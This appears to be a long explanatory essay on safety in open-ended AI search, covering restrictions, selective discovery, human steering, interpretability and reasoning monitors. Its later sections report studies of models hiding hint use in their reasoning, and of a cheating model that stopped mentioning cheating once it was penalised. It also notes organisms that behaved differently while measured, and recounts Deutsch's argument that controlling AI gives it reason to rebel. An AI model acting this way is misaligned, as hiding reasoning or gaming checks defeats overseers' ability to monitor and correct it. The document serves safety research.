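Stanley acknowledged in Quanta Magazine (2019) that an algorithm so creative that he can't be sure what it will produce is very interesting as research but "a harder sell commercially". He was talking about usefulness, and he responded by showing that novelty search could also solve problems.

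### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch objects to restrictions on different grounds. His 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* argues that a truly general AI would be a person, in the sense that it would come up with its own explanations and reasons for acting. People make progress by guessing and then criticising their guesses, including guesses about what is worth wanting. If an AI's makers barred it from having certain ideas, or from questioning a goal they had fixed, Deutsch thinks they would either have failed to build a general AI or have crippled one. He also thinks that controlling such a mind would be wrong in the way slavery is wrong, and would give it good reason to rebel.

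Deutsch's argument has little to do with a search that fills a grid with robot gaits, because the search has no mind to cripple. It is more relevant to AI-generating algorithms, which are supposed to end in general intelligence. Even there, the argument is mostly about restricting thoughts, and a law can restrict actions without doing that. Laws against poisoning people, for example, don't stop novelists from writing about it. Deutsch wants such AIs to have the rights of people, who still have to obey the law.

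The answer depends mainly on whether creativity requires the freedom to revise one's own goals. Deutsch thinks it does, at least for a general mind. The orthogonality thesis suggests it doesn't, because it allows for a very capable system that pursues one fixed goal inventively and never revises it. Human examples don't settle the question. Many mathematicians never ask whether they ought to want proofs, and this doesn't seem to hurt their mathematics, but they are still free to question that goal.

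### Four places to put a restriction

Suppose a search designs molecules inside a simulator, in the hope of finding medicines, and might come across a poison.

The designer could refuse to simulate any molecule that looks likely to be poisonous. The search then loses the molecule, the information from simulating it, and everything that might have descended from it. It also loses harmless molecules that look like poisons, because the designer has to judge them before seeing any results. These losses are large, so the rule makes most sense when the evaluation is itself dangerous, for example when a robot makes and tests each molecule in a real laboratory.

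A less restrictive rule is to simulate every candidate molecule and delete the poisons afterwards. The designer then judges by a result instead of a guess, so there should be fewer mistakes. But the search can't build on a deleted molecule, so it will miss any medicine it could only reach through a poison. The computer also briefly stores the recipe for each poison.

Alternatively, the search could keep the poisons in its archive and generate new candidates from them, while nothing leaves the simulator without approval. This would preserve every stepping stone inside the simulator, but it would hinder discoveries that need the real world, because no simulator is perfectly accurate.

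Ecoffet and colleagues thought that many of the near-term risks of open-ended search would come from agents that work in simulation but fail outside it. Studying this problem directly requires a physical robot, a simulated copy of it and a real version of the simulated world, which for a system like POET would mean building all the obstacle courses by hand. They suggested using two simulators instead, a rough one for the search and a more accurate one to stand in for reality. The simplest version would change some of the physical constants in POET's simulator and test which walkers can still walk. Using two simulators would save money and let designers test an artifact before using it in the real world.

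The designer could also limit the pace, for example by pausing after every hundred new molecules until someone has looked at them. The search can still reach every molecule it could before, but it takes longer, which can be a disadvantage when a competitor isn't pausing. Limiting how much each molecule may differ from its parent is riskier for discovery, because some useful changes may only be possible in one large step.

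The stepping-stone argument is therefore a serious objection to rules about what the search may evaluate or keep, but a very weak one to rules about what may leave the simulator, or how fast.

### How many routes does a rule close?

Some invented numbers help to illustrate the cost of rules about evaluating and keeping. Suppose a discovery lies five steps away, each step depends on one particular niche, and a safety rule closes each niche with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The route stays open with probability

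0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A rule that closes a tenth of the niches blocks about 41% of discoveries five steps away and about 88% of those twenty steps away.

Now suppose that two niches would do equally well at each step. Both are closed with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the route stays open with probability

(1 − 0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.95

Spare niches are most useful if the search can switch between them. If each step has two niches, each with an independent 90% chance of being open, a search that can switch at every step has about a 95% chance of finding an open route through five steps and an 82% chance through twenty. With two separate five-step routes and no switching, the chance that at least one is open is about 83%. MAP-Elites allows switching.

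A more accurate rule would help as much as the spare niches. If the rule closed only 1% of niches, a single five-step route would also stay open 95% of the time.

Assuming independence is optimistic, though. A rule against poisons closes related niches together, and if the two niches at each step always closed together, the spare would add nothing and the chance would drop back to 59%. Nobody knows how many spare niches a typical discovery has. The long-running *E. coli* experiment suggests that the number varies, since all twelve populations evolved faster growth but only one evolved the ability to use citrate.

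### Finding good things without ever trying bad ones

Ecoffet and colleagues gave the name "selective discovery" to the problem of finding desirable results without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. They asked how far this is possible and, where it is, what resources are needed to reach a given level of confidence. They also proposed two benchmarks.

One proposed experiment uses a MAP-Elites search that evolves images, with a niche for each kind of object that an image-recognition network can name. The experimenter gives the search a list of desirable niches and a list of forbidden ones. It has to find high-scoring images for every desirable niche without ever finding one for a forbidden niche. The search has access to both lists, and the researcher designs its incentives by deciding which stored images it should breed from. Relationships between niches might help. If rifles were forbidden,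 for example, the search might avoid breeding from revolvers. Images with a faint, low-scoring resemblance to a rifle would be allowed.

In the other benchmark, which is simpler and stricter, novelty search must find as many new ways of moving through a maze as possible without ever evaluating a robot that hits a wall.

The longer a search runs, the harder it is to ensure that no candidate ever crashes. If one candidate in a thousand hits a wall, a search that evaluates 100,000 candidates will produce about 100 crashes on average. For a 95% chance of no crashes, the rate would have to be about one in two million. The search would therefore need a very accurate way to predict crashes before each candidate runs.

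Neither benchmark seems to have caught on. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) were still asking for benchmarks designed for open-ended AI in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, an earlier version of their paper on the "impossible triangle". But several lines of work come close to selective discovery in other ways.

Sui and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, worked outwards from points already known to be safe. In a simplified version, suppose a tested robot controller stays 10 centimetres from the wall, and the researcher knows that changing the controller by one unit can bring the robot at most 2 centimetres closer. Any controller within 5 units is then safe to try. If one of these stays 12 centimetres from the wall, everything within 6 units of it is safe too, and the safe region grows. The full method uses statistical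 estimates of how the outcome varies, and Sui and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, it very probably never tests an unsafe point.

This method needs a safe starting point and a correct limit on how quickly things can change. Such a limit is plausible for some machines but not for something as fragile as a Core War program. The method also can't reach an excellent controller that lies beyond a region where every controller crashes, as expected from the stepping-stone argument.

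In *Trial without Error* (Saunders and colleagues, 2018), which Ecoffet and colleagues cite, a person spent about four hours watching an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any catastrophic move. A model then learned to imitate the blocking. It prevented all catastrophes when they were simple, without harming the agent's learning, but only some when they were more complex. Open-ended search is likely to be one of the harder cases, because it keeps producing situations that the person never saw.

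The closest work in quality diversity may be *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022). The robot had to build up a varied collection of gaits while staying inside training zones with obstacles. A learned model predicted what a gait would do before the robot tried it, and the algorithm used these predictions to choose gaits that would bring the robot back to its zone. The robot learned a full collection under these strict limits without anyone having to carry it back. The method was mainly meant to save that labour, so its purpose differs from that of the 2020 benchmark, but both would need the same kind of prediction.

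Most other work on quality diversity under constraints addresses an easier problem. Game designers, for instance, have used constrained versions of MAP-Elites to generate dungeons that players can finish. These algorithms evaluate many unplayable dungeons and often breed from them, which is fine because evaluating a bad dungeon does no harm.

### When a rule helps the search

In 2010, Lehman and Stanley found that a restriction could improve novelty search. Novelty search rewards robots for stopping in new places, and a robot that can leave the maze has endless new places to stop. So they added a minimal criterion, such as staying inside the maze, and scored robots for novelty only if they met it. In two maze experiments, this method solved the mazes more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search for the goal.

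A restriction can only shrink the set of things a search could in principle find. But a real search has a limited number of attempts, and the restriction kept this one from wasting them outside the maze. The result depends on somebody knowing that the solution lay inside the maze, and people writing safety rules don't usually have that kind of knowledge. The rule also determined only which robots could reproduce, so it didn't prevent any robot from leaving the maze.

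Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested how strict such a rule should be. They used Chromaria, a simulated world whose creatures are small coloured shapes, each with a neural network that senses nearby colours and controls its movement. To reproduce, a creature has to travel to a spot where the ground matches its own colours closely enough and plant itself there. Its body then becomes part of the ground, which changes where later creatures can plant, and there is no other competition.

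Soros and colleagues ran the world 50 times from the same first creature, changing only how close the match had to be. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. They sorted the creatures into 216 colour categories and counted how many categories each run had filled by the end.

| Match required | Runs | Average categories filled | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Hardly any change; the creatures kept the first one's colours |
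| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady change in both bodies and behaviour |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Chaos at first, then the creatures stopped planting and the world stopped changing |

Without any rule, every creature reproduced regardless of what it did, so the creatures lost the ability to plant, and crashing into walls became common. These runs filled as many categories as the runs with the loosest rule, so a researcher who measured creativity only by that number would have missed the decline.

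Chromaria is good evidence that an unrestricted search is not always the most creative. It is weaker evidence for safety rules, because its colour rule required creatures to keep a skill, and that skill kept the search interesting. A rule that only forbids harm requires no skill, so a robot that does nothing would satisfy it.

Raising the required match from 87.5% to 95%, the strictest setting, cut the number of filled categories by more than two-thirds, so filter designers have reason to be careful about how strict they make the rule. Soros and colleagues say that a longer run might partly make up for a rule that is too strict.

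A strict rule doesn't necessarily reject many creatures. In all the runs with a rule, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over time because the population adapted to the rule. A safety team that saw its filter rejecting fewer and fewer artifacts might conclude that the filter barely restricted the search, but the search might just have settled into the small region that the filter allows.

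Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, went further and removed the novelty score. They evolved mazes and maze-solving agents together. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and routes through them, and the mazes became more complex. These pass-or-fail tests drive the search instead of holding it back, since each population can keep finding new ways to pass. Brant and Stanley present the result as a step towards open-ended search and don't claim to have achieved it.

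Sheth and colleagues suggest adding safety constraints to this algorithm. For example, an agent might have to solve a maze without touching a wall. Agents that crashed would then have no descendants, and mazes that no agent could solve safely would die out. But the constraints would only affect which agents and mazes the algorithm keeps. It would still run the crashing agents once, so it wouldn't pass the 2020 wall benchmark.

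In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015) studied how to use unplayable game levels in a search for varied, playable ones. Their algorithms kept playable and unplayable levels in separate populations and bred from both. Playable children of unplayable parents joined the playable population. Under some conditions, this produced larger and more varied sets of playable levels than novelty search with a single population. The best method depended on the kind of level and on how the program altered it.

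For safety, this suggests quarantining dangerous designs and continuing to breed from them, so that a poisonous design can still lead to a medicine. This recovers much of what deletion loses, but it also leaves someone with a growing collection of dangerous designs. That is fine if the designs are unplayable game levels, but much less acceptable if they are viruses.

### What preference training does to variety

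Many newer open-ended systems use a language model to suggest variations, so whatever narrows the model's output also narrows the search. Developers usually train these models on human preferences to make them helpful as well as harmless. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

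*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied the finished models' answers are by giving 20 leading models the same requests several times and counting the meaningfully different answers. The models gave considerably less variety than human writers, and larger models often gave less than smaller ones from the same family. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one increased the variety, so the models could still produce some of what was missing.

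That comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the models differ in many other ways. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) came closer by comparing models trained on preferences with models trained only to imitate good answers. Preference training made the answers substantially less varied, although the models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

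Training on human preferences can make a model give one answer most of the time even when people only slightly prefer it. In the standard method, training ideally multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the chances to add up to 1. Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose a model gives three harmless answers equally often, and people slightly prefer the first, so the scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. With β = 1, the first answer's share rises from 33% to 38%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 79%, and the other two fall to about 11% each.

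Scores that only penalize harm can leave the harmless answers as varied as before. For example, a model might give three harmless answers and one harmful answer equally often, with a score of 0 for each harmless answer and −1 for the harmful one. With β = 0.1, the harmful answer almost disappears and the three harmless ones get about a third each.

Real preference scores mix taste with safety, and harmful answers often share features with harmless ones, so real systems will be less clear-cut than this calculation. But it suggests that ranking causes most of the loss of novelty. That matches the Picbreeder case, where breeding from the closest match to a target failed and letting people drop the dull pictures worked. If so, a developer who wants a safe and inventive generator has more reason to worry about training it towards a single favourite answer than about training it away from dangerous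 ones.

Nobody has shown how much this matters to a complete open-ended search. A search can ask the model for alternatives, as NoveltyBench did, and the search's archive will reject repeats. But repeats still cost money to generate. If 90% of the suggestions are one familiar idea, it takes ten suggestions on average to get one that is different.

### Safety, speed and novelty

In the "impossible triangle" of Sheth and colleagues, speed is the rate at which a system produces artifacts, novelty is how different each one is, and safety is keeping to constraints set in advance. Which of the three to give up depends on the use. A company looking for medicines should accept slower and less adventurous exploration, while a video game can sacrifice some safety because little can go wrong. Self-driving cars need quick, reliable responses more than new ideas.

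Sheth and colleagues vary in how strongly they state the claim. In the 2025 text, they write that improving two of the three "often" compromises the third, but in the caption to their diagram they write that all three "cannot be satisfied simultaneously". In the later version, they write that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of the researchers works, says only that constraining a system too tightly may limit its creativity.

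The weakest version of this objection is surely true, and part of the strong version follows from the definitions. If safety means obeying constraints, then every constraint removes some artifacts, so a search with unlimited time can never find a more novel artifact because a constraint was added.

The strong claim fails for real searches, which have limited time. Lehman and Stanley's robots did better with a rule. Better checking can also improve safety without slowing the search or removing harmless designs. Suppose a search produces 1,000 designs a day, ten of them harmful, and reviewers can check 100. If they pick at random, they will catch one harmful design on average and miss nine. If an automatic screen picks the 100 most suspicious designs, including nine of the harmful ones, the reviewers will catch nine and miss one. Sheth and colleagues recommend this kind of layered checking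 themselves.

Once checking is as good as anyone can make it, there is still a trade-off, and more safety does mean fewer or tamer designs. But Sheth and colleagues give no evidence that any existing system is near that limit. They support the triangle with examples but don't derive or measure it. An experiment like the one in Chromaria could measure part of it by running the same search under several strengths of safety rule and at several speeds, and recording how many designs each combination produced and how tame they were.

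### The constraints that Sheth and colleagues propose

One of their proposals is to cap novelty by keeping exploration within a set distance of what is already familiar and safe. In the earlier example of novelty search on a line, the archive holds results at 0, 1 and 2, and a candidate's score is its average distance to the two nearest results. A candidate at 5 scores 3.5, so a cap of 2 rules it out. A candidate at 3 scores 1.5 and joins the archive. A candidate at 4 then scores 1.5 as well, and once it is added, so does one at 5. The cap delays the search by two steps and leaves intermediate results that someone could inspect, but it doesn't stop the search from reaching 5, even if 5 is dangerous.

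A cap on novelty relative to past results limits how fast the search can move. If the cap were instead relative to a fixed set of safe results, the search would eventually run out of new things to find. Sheth and colleagues want the measure of novelty to account for both past behaviour and safety constraints, but they don't work out how.

They also suggest a complexity budget, which would keep artifacts simple enough for people to understand and evaluate. People could raise or lower the budget over time. This could fit well with the 2024 definition of open-endedness if the observer is human.

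Their remaining proposal is a set of rules that the system must never break, either specific prohibitions or general principles that a language model interprets in new situations. They accept that rules cut off part of the search space, but say that the system can still explore the rest and so stays open-ended. That is true only if the rest is large enough and connected. Suppose a search moves through the whole numbers one step at a time, and a rule forbids even numbers. Infinitely many odd numbers remain, but a search that starts at 1 can't reach any of the others. If it can move two steps at a time, it can reach them all. A designer who adds a prohibition may therefore also need to let the search take bigger steps, which is in tension with a cap on novelty.

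Sheth and colleagues consider three objections to putting so much effort into safety. Too much caution might hold back the field. Today's systems might be too weak to do much harm, so the work could wait. Or open-ended systems might be impossible to control, which would make safeguards futile.

Sheth and colleagues argue in the conference version that safety work can't wait for large-scale deployment, because existing safety methods are unlikely to be enough by themselves. Their most useful answer to the objection that such work is futile is in the discussion of rules, where they say that rules can't cover every kind of unsafe behaviour but can still prevent some failures. They also define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, which a team can do partly even though it can't guarantee perfect safety.

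The futility objection is also weaker than it seems, because people who can't control what a search invents can often still isolate or stop the search. If they couldn't do that either, the sensible choice would be not to run it.

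## Can people steer the search and understand what it makes?

Isolating a search limits the harm it can do but doesn't improve what it produces. To steer a search, people need a way to specify what they want while it runs, and enough understanding of its results to know what to ask for next. Ecoffet and colleagues called for research on both in 2020, as did Hughes and colleagues in 2024. Researchers have built several methods for each, but they have mostly tested whether people's input makes a search faster or more interesting, and seldom whether it makes the search safer.

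### Breeding pictures by hand

In interactive evolution, a person picks which candidates become the parents of the next generation, so nobody has to write a scoring function. The best-known example is Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. Lehman and colleagues recount that Stanley got the idea for novelty search from a picture of a car that had unexpectedly been bred from one of an alien's face.

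The main weakness of interactive evolution is that people get bored, usually giving up after 10 to 20 generations, which is often too early for anything good to appear. Picbreeder's solution was branching, which let anyone continue breeding from a copy of a picture that another visitor had published. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that the last breeder of a published picture had spent about 20 generations on it on average, but that the total was about 151 when earlier breeders' generations were included. Only about 2% of the 763 top-rated lines of pictures had needed 20 generations or fewer.

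By August 2010, three years after it opened, the site had over 7,500 published pictures. But most visitors showed little interest in breeding any, and ten users had published more than half of the top-rated pictures. Sharing the work made long searches possible, but the searches still depended on a few enthusiasts.

Secretan and colleagues also found that most top-rated pictures did not descend from top-rated parents, which is why the site kept every picture. This is a problem for filtering by popularity, because deleting unpopular pictures would have removed the ancestors of many popular ones.

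Earlier systems pooled everyone's votes, which tended to produce mediocre compromises. Picbreeder avoided this by letting each user breed their own line of images, which nobody else could stop. This works well for pictures, but if the site had bred viruses, one user with bad intentions could have continued a line that everyone else had abandoned.

### A few dozen choices

Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, tried to get more out of each human choice. They reused the mazes in which novelty search had first beaten goal-driven search. Six people who knew the field looked at the paths of about a dozen simulated robots, picked the promising ones, and chose what the computer would do next. It could breed a single new generation, run novelty search in the background until it had a set of new behaviours, or optimise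 the chosen robots for closeness to the goal.

Each person solved each of two mazes five times, for a total of 30 runs per maze. On the harder maze, they needed 7,481 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone. Goal-driven search solved that maze in only 4 of 30 runs. People made about 32 choices per run, in less than seven minutes, and asked for novelty search most often.

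One objection is that the people could see the maze and the robots couldn't. Woolley and Stanley therefore also ran an automatic search that rewarded robots for passing markers along the correct route. It needed 26,954 evaluations, far more than the people needed. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice warning signs that would be hard to write into a score, such as a robot doubling back on itself. Still, a maze seen from above is easier to judge than most search problems.

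Ecoffet and colleagues cited later work by the same pair as evidence that human input makes a search more efficient, and asked whether it could also make the search's products safer. The maze experiment didn't test this, but its numbers give some idea of how much people supervised. If they looked at 12 robots before each of their 32 choices, they saw about 384 of the 7,481 that ran, or about 5%. Running the rest unwatched is fine in a simulated maze, but a person supervising this way couldn't have stopped a dangerous robot from running.

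### Why people can't look at everything

Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that people could help by selecting parents, changing the incentives during a run, stopping an agent that is about to cause harm, or breeding from the finished products. All of these take time, and large searches produce far more candidates than anyone could check. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that uses a language model to evolve other programs, took about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. A person who spent one minute on each iteration, eight hours a day, would need more than 2,000 working days.

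In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested testing whether models of human preferences, which researchers already used in ordinary reinforcement learning, could guide open-ended evolution. They hoped such models could make a small amount of human judgement go further.

A preference model, like a safety check, can go out of date as the search moves away from its earlier results, so its users have to keep collecting human judgements.

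### Learning what counts as different

Lehman and Clune, two of the three people behind the 2020 paper, later helped to build a method that does this. MAP-Elites normally needs a person to choose the features that define its grid, such as a robot's height and weight. That is hard for pictures, because nobody can easily list the ways in which two pictures of a bear may differ. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, let the algorithm learn the features from human judgements of similarity:

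1. The algorithm generates some random results and shows a person three of them. The person says which of two results is more like the third, the reference.
2. A small model turns each result into a few numbers, which serve as its position on a map. Training moves the result that the person called similar closer to the reference and moves the other one away.
3. MAP-Elites divides the map into niches and searches for the best result in each.
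4. As better results appear, the algorithm collects judgements on those too, adjusts the map, files the existing results in their new places and continues the search.

The training in step 2 tries to reduce this penalty:

penalty = max(0, m + d(reference, similar) − d(reference, different))

Here d is the distance between two results on the map and m is a margin that the researcher chooses. Suppose m is 1, the similar result is 3 away from the reference and the different one is 2 away. The map wrongly places the different result closer to the reference, and the penalty is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. If training changes the distances to 1 and 3, the sum is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the penalty is 0 and that example no longer changes the model.

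Ding and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, a maze and an image generator. For the arm, they summed the quality of the best solution found in each niche, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their method scored 72.5, close to the 74.8 that MAP-Elites reached with the correct features. A version that learned the map only once, at the start, scored 54.5, which supports the worry about preference models going out of date. These scores count every solution found during the search, but the solutions kept at the end scored only 56.4 because the learned map didn't quite match the real one. In the maze, the gap between the final collection and everything found was larger (22.5 against 42.7), and updating the map didn't improve the final collection.

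In the arm and maze experiments, a program supplied the "human" judgements by measuring the true distances, so these tests show what the method can do with perfectly consistent feedback. For images, the judgements came from a model trained on people's opinions. The method produced more varied pictures than generating many and keeping those that best matched the request. In a blind test with 50 people, 58% preferred its sets of pictures and 32% preferred the others.

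*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method that also learned from people what counts as different. Its results were more varied by people's standards than those of a method without human feedback.

Neither method includes a check for harmful results. Ding and colleagues measured quality, variety and people's preferences, and wrote in their impact statement that no particular social consequence needed highlighting. People's sense of similarity could also hide a danger. For example, a household robot that steps around a sleeping cat and one that steps on it may have almost identical gaits, so a person comparing the gaits would put them in the same niche.

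But the method could help with safety if people were instead asked which of two robots is closer to the reference in how dangerous it is. The algorithm would then learn a map that groups dangerous robots together. That would help with selective discovery, which needs niches that separate harmful results from harmless ones.

### Letting a language model decide what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) removes people from the loop altogether. An agent in a rich world could practise endlessly without learning anything worthwhile, for instance by arranging cutlery in slightly different ways. Formulas for measuring interestingness tended to reward such trivial variation, so OMNI uses a language model to judge what is interesting instead.

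It combines the model's answer with a measure of learning progress, which is roughly

progress = | recent success rate − longer-term success rate |

If an agent's recent success rate on a task is 35% and its longer-term rate is 20%, its progress is 0.15. Tasks that are still impossible or already mastered score about 0. The agent practises most on tasks with high progress. The language model is given a list of the tasks the agent already does well and labels the others interesting or boring. The program then multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

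In one test world, a simplified version of Minecraft, the agent could learn to collect one piece of wood, two pieces, and so on up to ten. If it is making equal progress on all ten tasks, it will spend a tenth of its time on the basic one. If the nine variants are labelled boring and each is given a weight of 0.001, the basic task gets 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.001), or about 99%, of that time.

Zhang and colleagues filled this world with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. Their other test world, BabyAI, is a grid of small rooms in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball". They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. They repeated each experiment ten times, and the table gives the median number of tasks learned.

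| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | BabyAI tasks (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the language model | 14 | 82 | 8 |

The language model helped even with the boring tasks, presumably because skills carry over. It also did almost as well as an ideal judge the researchers built for comparison. But in the main test, the researchers had made the boring tasks by adding numbers to interesting ones, so it was fairly obvious which tasks counted as interesting. The results are good evidence that a language model can spot repetition, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a promising idea that looks dull to most people.

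These experiments measured efficiency, through the number of tasks the agents learned and how often they succeeded. The paper opens by stating that the benefits of powerful AI depend on solving its safety problems, and cites the 2020 paper, but the language model was used to find interesting and learnable tasks.

A third test, in a simulated kitchen, shows why that matters. GPT-4 invented the tasks and also wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. When the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick anything up, GPT-4 suggested that it learn to pick up the knife and to slice the potato with it. Both tasks were sensible, but the code for the slicing task checked only that the potato and the knife had been visible and that the potato ended up sliced, so an agent that then dropped the knife on the floor would have passed.

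*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a later version that generates the code for whole new tasks, has a second check. It compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive and asks a language model whether the task is still interesting. A designer could also ask at this point whether the task is dangerous, with little extra work.

### Who checks the judge?

Hughes and colleagues describe such a judge as a proxy observer, a model inside the system that steers it towards things the human observer would find new and learnable. This solves the problem of scale, but only to the extent that the proxy's judgments match the person's. Sheth and colleagues warn that models of interestingness may not reflect human values, so a search could fill up with novel but misleading results that give people a false sense of progress.

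The risk grows when the search is rewarded for scoring well with the judge. In OMNI, the model mostly labelled a fixed list of tasks, which could not adapt to it. But a search that breeds from whatever the judge scores highest can exploit any flaw in the judge, much as the search in the program-repair experiment exploited the missing answer files. People would have to keep checking a sample of the judge's decisions, including some rejections.

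Besides layered checking, Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve alongside the search, to keep the checks up to date. An evolving overseer is also an open-ended system, and they don't explain who would notice if it went wrong.

### Explaining machines that nobody designed

A person can steer a search to some extent by looking only at its results, as the maze experiment showed, but results don't always show how a system will behave in other settings. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore wanted better interpretability methods, which are ways to find out how an AI system works inside. Common methods include identifying which neurons led to a decision and generating the inputs that most excite a particular neuron. These methods take a lot of manual work and often suit only one type of network.

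Open-ended search makes networks harder to understand because it may invent new types that learn in their own ways. Neuroscientists have studied the brain, a product of evolution, for well over a century and still can't explain it fully. If a search produced a new design every week, people couldn't keep up by hand. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore called for automatic methods that work on designs nobody has seen. They admitted that the problem is hard to state precisely enough for a machine to learn, and suggested starting by applying existing methods to the agents that current searches produce.

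Picbreeder already had a small tool of this kind. Each picture came from a small evolved network, and visitors could open a viewer that showed the pattern produced at every node, change a connection and see how the picture changed. This worked because each node's output was an image, which is rarely true of a network that controls a robot. In the maze experiment, the robots that people had guided to success on the harder maze had networks with 0.5 hidden nodes on average, compared with 3.3 for those from novelty search alone. Steering may therefore sometimes produce results that are easier to understand, although networks this small are simple in either case.

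Automatic explanation has advanced most for language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what a neuron in the older model GPT-2 responded to, based on text that activated it. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the prediction matched the actual activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and most scored badly. Even a good description of one neuron explains little about what thousands of them do together.

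Anthropic went further in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), giving AI agents interpretability tools and asking them to investigate a model with a deliberately planted flaw. A single agent seldom found the cause, but pooling the findings of many agents helped. This is closer to what an open-ended search would need, because the agents choose what to investigate. But both projects studied language models of a familiar design, so it is unclear from their results whether the methods would work on an evolved network, whose neurons might not be individually meaningful.

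### Teaching grandmasters

Hughes and colleagues thought that automatic interpretability would have to explain anything an open-ended system could produce, which is a demanding requirement. As an alternative, they suggested systems designed to teach the people who watch them. This fits their view that an open-ended system must remain learnable for its observers.

Schut and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had become stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it seemed to be missing from human play.

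Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through positions that illustrated these ideas. They first tried to find the best move themselves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

This is encouraging, since the players already knew more about chess than almost anyone. But there were only four of them, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. The researchers also counted an answer as right if it agreed with AlphaZero, which makes sense in chess because the program is so much stronger than people. With a medicine or a household robot, people would want to learn when the system is wrong, and teaching them to agree with it could make that harder. AlphaZero also wasn't built to teach, so the researchers had to extract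 the lessons from its network, whose design they knew well.

### Agents that think aloud

Another way to understand an agent is to have it state its plans. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained agents in BabyAI to copy the thoughts behind a demonstration as well as the actions. One part of the network writes a short thought in English, and another part uses that thought, the instruction and what the agent can see to choose an action. These agents learned much faster than agents that copied only actions, and their advantage grew as the tasks became less like those in training.

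Hu and Clune also tested safety directly, unlike most of the work on steering. They declared certain behaviours unsafe, such as touching red objects, and stopped an agent whenever its stated thoughts showed that it was about to do one. This almost eliminated the unsafe behaviour. The method needed no retraining, so people could change the list of forbidden behaviours at any time. Sheth and colleagues cite this work when they recommend that open-ended systems keep readable records of their reasoning.

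The method relies on the thoughts being faithful, meaning that they reflect what the agent will do. There was good reason to expect this in the experiment, because the example thoughts came from a program that solved the tasks, and they described its plan. Training on recordings of people would be less reliable, because people who talk while they work leave things out and sometimes mislead. Even in this experiment, the agent could see the instruction and the room without reading its own thought, so the network's design did not force it to do what it had said.

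*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) put this assumption to a harder test, using language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. If an agent stated its unsafe plans only 25% of the time, a monitor that caught every stated plan would still miss three-quarters of the unsafe plans.

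A model's written reasoning may reveal more on hard tasks than tests with hints suggest. Using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can easily leave it out of what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that models may have to write down their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without it. A complicated harmful plan would then be easier to spot than a simple one. The paper also calls this opportunity for monitoring fragile, because changes in how developers train models could remove it.

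In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers had one model read the reasoning of another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. This caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with about 60% when the monitor saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the cheating model in training for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

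In open-ended search, stopping an agent usually affects which agents have descendants. If Hu and Clune's check ran inside a system like POET, agents that stated an unsafe plan would be halted, score badly and die out, while agents that did the same thing without saying so would survive. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved in much the same way to hold back only while he was measuring them. A designer could reduce this selection pressure by having the monitor alert people without changing any agent's score or chance of reproducing, but unsafe agents would then keep reproducing until somebody responded.

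## Were open-ended systems that write and run code contained?

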